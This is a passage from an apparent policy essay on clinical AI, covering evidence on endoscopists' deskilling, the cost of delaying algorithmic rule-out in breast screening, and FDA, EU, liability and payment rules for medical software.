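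The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt, because even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it arrived. They may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, but a change in patients or workload that affected every examination could also explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the missed growths may have been mostly small. The Polish researchers, replying to letters about the study, said it was designed to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

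A later Norwegian trial is closer to what happens when a hospital withdraws an algorithm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the software was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for the mix of patients, their rate after removal was no different from their rate before the software.

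The trial therefore found no lasting harm or lasting learning. A moderate loss is still possible, because the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%. The trial also does not contradict the Polish study, which measured unaided work while the doctors were still using the software on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software.

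Other results are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the study, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software did better unaided, but the study included only six people.

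All of this concerns software in a secondary role, where the doctor still examines every patient. Nobody has measured what happens to radiologists who stop seeing the mammograms that an algorithm clears. They would get no practice on those images, so they could lose more skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of work with and without it. A screening programme could combine both with its other checks. It could slip the 1,000 cleared mammograms chosen for rereading into radiologists' ordinary lists without a label, which would audit the algorithm and keep the readers in practice. It could also suspend clearing for one week every few months. Two radiologists would then read about 385 extra mammograms each, which adds up to just over five hours of reading. If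 the programme cannot find readers for that week, its demotion rule needs a different fallback, such as an agreement with another hospital to read the cases.

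## Deciding how fast to move: permission, liability and the cost of delay

How quickly an algorithm gets a primary role depends on regulators, courts and insurers as well as on the software, so an accurate one can wait years while a poorly tested one may be promoted quickly. Officials can act too early or too late, but the harm from delay is much harder to see. A woman whose cancer was on a mammogram that no human read can find out what happened and sue, whereas one whose cancer a better method would have caught last year will probably never know. Officials therefore have more reason to fear acting too early, even when waiting does more harm.

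### What a year's delay costs

AITIC, the Córdoba trial, allows a rough estimate of the effect of delay. Under its AI strategy, radiologists did not read low-scoring mammograms and received AI advice on the rest. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. With the same gain, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,000 more cancers annually. The table scales up the trial's other results in the same way.

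| | Change per million women screened |
|---|---|
| Cancers found | about 960 more (confidence interval 420 to 1,540) |
| In situ cancers | about 450 more |
| Invasive cancers | about 510 more |
| Women recalled | about 7,100 more |
| Healthy women recalled | about 6,100 more |
| Human readings | about 1.27 million fewer |

The headline figure overstates the harm of waiting. Nearly half of the extra cancers are in situ, and some of those would never have caused symptoms. Others would have been found at the next screen, so a delay only postpones many diagnoses. The gain is also probably largest in the first round, when a more sensitive method finds cancers that the old one has been missing for years. Two years of delay would therefore do less than twice as much harm as one.

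The result may not transfer to other places. In the large European studies, which gave the software different roles, the increase in cancers found ranged from 4% in Stockholm to 29% in MASAI. Applied to Córdoba's starting rate, those increases would mean finding between 250 and 1,800 more cancers a year.

A programme can get this gain without letting the algorithm decide, because the gain came from the algorithm's advice. Reading the low-scoring mammograms as well would have found up to 11 more cancers, or about 350 per million women. The loss from delaying rule-out is therefore radiologists' time.

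The 1.27 million readings would take less time than it may seem. At 25 to 39 seconds each, the range in the London and German studies, they would take 8,800 to 13,800 hours a year, though tomosynthesis takes longer. Finding each cancer among the low-scoring mammograms would take 25 to 39 hours of reading. A programme with enough radiologists might well decide to spend that time. The same hours are worth far more where a shortage of readers delays results or keeps some women from being screened at all.

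### When to act before the evidence is complete

A programme can compare the two errors with a simple calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the new role turns out worse than the established method. If the role works, it prevents *b* serious harms a year, and if it fails, it causes *h*. A trial would take *w* years, and a programme that promoted the algorithm now would need *d* years to notice a failure and reverse it. Acting now is better when

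(1 − *q*) × *b* × *w* > *q* × *h* × *d*

Suppose *q* is 30%, *b* is 300 late diagnoses a year, *h* is 900 a year and the trial takes four years. Waiting would lead to an expected 840 late diagnoses (0.7 × 300 × 4). Acting now would lead to an expected 270 (0.3 × 900) for every year that a failure continues. The programme should therefore act now only if it could detect and reverse a failure within about three years. A British screening programme needs three years to count one year's interval cancers, so it should probably wait. An insulin program's errors show up within days, so *d* is tiny and waiting is much harder to justify.

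The inputs are guesses, and *d* is the easiest to underestimate, because a hospital that has lost its readers can't reverse a decision on the day it notices a problem. But the calculation shows that good monitoring and a working fallback justify promoting the algorithm sooner, as well as protecting patients afterward.

A programme could introduce the algorithm's new role at half of its sites, chosen at random, rather than at all or none of them. This halves the expected harm from moving too early or too late, and it provides the comparison group that most early adopters lack.

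### Why the evidence arrives late

The MASAI trial recruited women in 2021 and 2022 and reported its final results in 2026. By then, newer versions of its software were on sale, so a hospital buying the current version has strong evidence only about an older one. If it insists on trial evidence for the exact version it buys, it may never buy anything.

Part of this lag is avoidable. A programme that screens a million women a year could recruit as many as MASAI's 105,934 in under six weeks, and the 500,000 or so needed to show that an equally good method is non-inferior in about six months. But it would still have to wait two or three years for the interval cancers to appear.

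Regulators have four main ways to shorten the wait.

| Remedy | Example | What it speeds up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | NICE's three-year recommendation of DERM for skin lesions | Patients get the software while the company gathers the missing evidence | Hospitals may come to depend on it before the decision is due |
| Pre-agreed change plan | The FDA's predetermined change control plans | The maker can update the software without a new application | It covers only changes that the maker foresaw |
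| Sandbox | Utah's prescribing pilots | A company can test a role that existing rules forbid | Pilots are small and often lack a comparison group |
| Approval by class of task | American software for diabetic eye disease | Later products follow a route that the first one opened | Two products for the same task can make different errors |

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it also created a category for retinal diagnostic software with its own requirements. Makers of later programs, such as EyeArt, could then seek clearance by showing that their product was as safe and effective as one already on the market. They didn't have to argue again that software should be allowed to do the task. This route gives less assurance about accuracy, because products for the same task can differ as much as the five tuberculosis programs in the CoDoC study did.

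Conditional approval works best when outcomes take a long time to appear, provided that the approval expires if the evidence does not arrive. It pairs well with a change plan, which lets the maker update the software while the follow-up continues.

### When American advice software escapes regulation

In the United States, how an algorithm is regulated depends partly on its role. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. In the National Law Review's summary, software is probably exempt from device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. It probably needs FDA oversight if it interprets images or signals, gives urgent instructions or doesn't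 show its reasoning.

All mammography software therefore counts as a device. For a program that suggests diagnoses from written notes, the most important condition for exemption is that it explain the basis for its recommendation well enough that the clinician "does not rely primarily" on it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes this condition as difficult for developers to meet. The exemption covers the software only in a secondary role, so the product no longer qualifies if a hospital starts acting on its output without a clinician's review.

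The January 2026 guidance loosened the rules slightly. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements just because a program gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This is called *enforcement discretion*: the agency keeps a rule but chooses not to apply it. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a specific diagnosis may also qualify if it does not analyse the images and a professional stays involved, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The day after issuing the new guidance, the FDA withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

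The weakness of this approach is that it depends on what clinicians could check, whether or not they do. A program with a clear explanation on every screen could in practice determine most decisions and still not be regulated as a device.

### The FDA's idea of examining software like doctors

Conversational systems fit these rules badly because one product may answer thousands of kinds of question. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

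The paper grades risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it gives information, and at successively higher levels it directs someone to act, acts under supervision, or acts with full autonomy. The other scale measures how much harm a wrong output could do. MedTech Dive gives two of the paper's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat and software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Both would act alone, but a mistake by the stroke software could kill the patient within hours.

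Information can also be risky. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high in risk even though the patient makes the final choice, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. This is better than simply separating advice from action, because a frightened patient at home has no way to check the advice.

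The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to testing such products, since nobody can test a chatbot on every possible conversation, just as no exam covers every case a doctor will meet. The maker would first run the finished product through a set of standard tests. Innolitics lists ten subjects, including recognising an emergency as a conversation unfolds, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, giving consistent answers when a question is reworded, and staying within the product's permitted tasks. Software would also fail if it sent everyone to hospital.

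The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could use past patients' data, run the product without showing its output to clinicians, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians assess real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and not every product would need a prospective study.

A medical exam works partly because people who pass it usually have other abilities that nobody tested, such as noticing that a patient looks ill. Software may pass the same exam without them. The exam also measures steps in care, which may not make patients healthier, as the Kenyan trial showed. A competency test is therefore useful for rejecting poor products, but a pass is only weak evidence that patients will benefit.

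The choice of comparator matters just as much. The FDA suggests measuring software against a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Software that matched the median clinician would improve care for patients who now see nobody, but would mean worse care for women whose mammograms two specialists now read.

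### Less proof before sale, more checks afterwards

The paper's most consequential idea is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a product is in use. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' FDA applications, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software in one population and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use.

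The argument is right about software that changes but barely covers slow or hidden harm. Suggested checks include rerunning the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for changes in performance. Rerunning the tests every night would quickly reveal that a supplier had altered the underlying model, but not that patients were dying of cancers the software had missed from the start. The trade therefore makes sense for products whose errors show up quickly and can be corrected, but much less sense for screening.

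The FDA may not make the trade anyway. Its guidance has long allowed data gathered after approval to fill some gaps, but Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. She also points out that the paper never explains how a maker should set design requirements for a product with variable outputs, although those requirements determine what counts as passing.

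*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, care providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. The AMA called for risk-based oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead of general "competency", since passing a broad exam might imply abilities that a product lacks. This objection is sound and matches the rule that evidence for one role doesn't carry over to another.

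The Chamber also warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design products around those lines. This is a fair concern for most of the scale. But software that acts with no approval is fundamentally different from software whose every decision a clinician approves, so a large jump in the evidence required between the two is reasonable.

There is also a dispute over who has authority to regulate software that performs a doctor's duties. The FDA regulates devices, while the states regulate the practice of medicine, and such software seems to fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's power over it.

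So far the FDA has moved cautiously. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites one clearance, for UpDoc, on 23 December 2025. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol determines the output, and a clinician supervises.

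### Devices that reach patients before authorisation

One American programme already lets companies gather evidence after patients start using a product. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out how a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. The pilot covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The first company chosen was Dexcom, according to The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device*.

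Companies must provide evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help, and a plan for collecting data on real patients. The FDA expects them to use those data to apply for authorisation later. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* adds that care providers must get "enhanced consent", which means telling patients that the device is part of a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data.

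These conditions address the weakest point of early access, which is that a company already allowed to sell its product has little reason to finish its research. But the FDA's published answers include no single deadline for all companies to apply. The agency will discuss timelines with each participant, so the conditions' effect will depend largely on how firmly it holds companies to the plan.

TEMPO also does little to speed up software's promotion to an independent role. Eligible devices must support clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The pilot could show sooner than a normal application would that software in a secondary role helps patients. A company that wanted its software to treat patients without a clinician's supervision would still need separate evidence and permission.

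### Earned authority, but no licence

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for *agentic* AI, software that carries out tasks as well as giving advice. Its central principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reported in *AMA* (2026). This goes further than the AMA's usual insistence on a doctor in the loop, because it implies that software might one day hold that authority.

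The AMA, however, holds that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In June its delegates adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). A proposal for the same meeting, AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), sought model laws that would stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing and stop the national federation of state medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI.

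Others take the idea of a licence more seriously. Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about whether doctors should supervise AI, but they wrote a licensing framework together with a colleague, Bergman, and the FDA's paper cites it. A licence is attractive because it can require an exam, supervised practice and regular renewal, and a board can take it away.

A doctor's licence covers the whole of medicine and belongs to a person who can lose their livelihood. Software is better suited to a permit that covers one version for one task and one group of patients, and that expires on a set date. Such a permit would give most of the benefits of a licence without implying that the software is a physician. It would also satisfy the AMA's principle of earned authority, though AMA members might still object.

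Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These systems would be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed support the plan.

The proposal is reasonable because a hospital that builds a model has the patients, records and engineers to check it, and meeting commercial rules may cost more than a tool for one hospital is worth. But building a model locally does not make it safe, as the Toronto kidney model showed. Any lighter route should require the hospital to run the model silently before using it in care, and should no longer apply if the hospital passes the model to others.

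### Classes, oversight and postponement in Europe

The European Union sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess any device above class I before it can carry the CE mark.

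This rule accounts for how serious an error would be but not for how independently the software acts. A program that advises a radiologist and one that clears mammograms alone could be in the same class, although the second needs much stronger evidence. Assessors examine the maker's stated purpose, so they can ask for more evidence, but the FDA's two scales make the difference in independence explicit.

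The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI above class I. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and those people must be aware of automation bias.

It does not plainly require a person to review every case. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so a screening director who monitors the results and can suspend the software might be enough for rule-out. But regulators could read the power to override "in any particular situation" more strictly, because nobody can override the result of a mammogram that no one has looked at unless something prompts them to look.

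The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products such as medical devices. Device law still regulates medical AI in the meantime, but the delay means that the first European programmes to use rule-out will have to decide for themselves what oversight is adequate.

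### Who is liable when something goes wrong

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to show that the care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from this general rule.

A doctor who follows bad advice from software is liable if a reasonable colleague would have questioned it. If the doctor overrides good advice, the software's record may become the patient's best evidence. In both cases, the doctor's safest choice is usually to do what most doctors would have done anyway. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm their decisions, not to improve them. AI can't do much good if doctors follow its advice only when it agrees with ordinary practice.

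Jurors may be more flexible than this suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Accepting the advice made the doctor look more reasonable when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting it had no similar effect when the AI recommended something unusual. However, participants judged short written cases without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses.

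When no doctor sees the algorithm's output, there is no individual doctor's decision to judge. The patient would have to make a claim against the software's maker or against the hospital, which chose the software, set the threshold and was responsible for monitoring it. A hospital with silent-run results, written limits and regular audits would have a much better defence than one that installed the software and never checked it.

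Suing the maker is harder in the United States, where courts have not settled when software counts as a product. A revised EU directive explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too difficult for the injured person to prove. That should help patients who have no access to the software's records.

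Even then, a woman whose mammogram went unread would find it hard to prove that this harmed her. Judging by the Norwegian study, two readers would probably have cleared her as well, and an expert who looks back at the image already knows where the cancer was. A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would be fairer to these women, and would let hospitals examine missed cancers without fear of creating evidence against themselves.

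Since 2019, AMA policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their systems' errors and carry insurance. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the association set out in more detail how it thinks the parties should share responsibility. The principle is sound because liability should fall on whoever can prevent the error. The maker can fix a faulty model, but only the hospital will know when it has bought a new scanner. A contract for an algorithm in a primary role should therefore state who is responsible for the software, the threshold, the local equipment and the monitoring.

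The worst arrangement is to name a doctor as responsible for a decision they have no real part in, because the patient then has someone to blame but nobody has the means to prevent the harm. Utah's prescription renewal pilots come close to this, since each prescription carries the name of a physician who may never see it.

### How payment rewards or blocks a primary role

Payment can hold back a good algorithm or spread a poor one. Medicare paid extra for the use of computer-aided detection as a second opinion, whatever the result, and American radiologists adopted it widely before anyone had shown that it helped.

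The same system discourages rule-out. American radiologists usually earn a fee for each mammogram they interpret, so a practice that let software clear 60% of them could lose most of those fees and still have to pay for the software. Federal law also requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. A publicly funded programme with salaried staff has the opposite incentive, since every reading it avoids frees time for other patients. This may be one reason most of the large trials have taken place in Europe.

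A separate payment can make it practical for clinics to let an algorithm decide. Since 2021, American clinics have had a billing code for retinal photographs that software reads without a doctor. The American Medical Association, which wants doctors to stay in charge, maintains the list of these codes and so helps decide which autonomous services clinics can bill for.

New companies face another obstacle because insurers want evidence from ordinary practice before they pay, but few hospitals will use a product that nobody pays for. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes the pilot as an attempt to solve this problem by combining early use, data collection and payment. The payment comes from ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition and ties them to results. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion*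 (2025) calls this outcome-aligned payment.

Paying for results is better than paying for each use of the software, because the provider gains nothing from a tool that doesn't work. It suits blood pressure and blood sugar, which staff can measure within weeks. The quick measures in cancer screening are a poor basis for payment, because a programme paid for each cancer found would profit from overdiagnosis, and one paid for fewer recalls would profit from missing cancers. Interval cancers are a better basis, but they take years to count, and their number varies by chance in small programmes.

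For rule-out, the payer could instead make the fee depend on monitoring, and refuse it for any quarter in which the programme did not reread a sample of the cleared mammograms or link its records to the cancer registry. In a programme that cleared 636,000 mammograms a year, rereading 5% of them would take 220 to 345 hours, a small part of the 8,800 to 13,800 hours saved.
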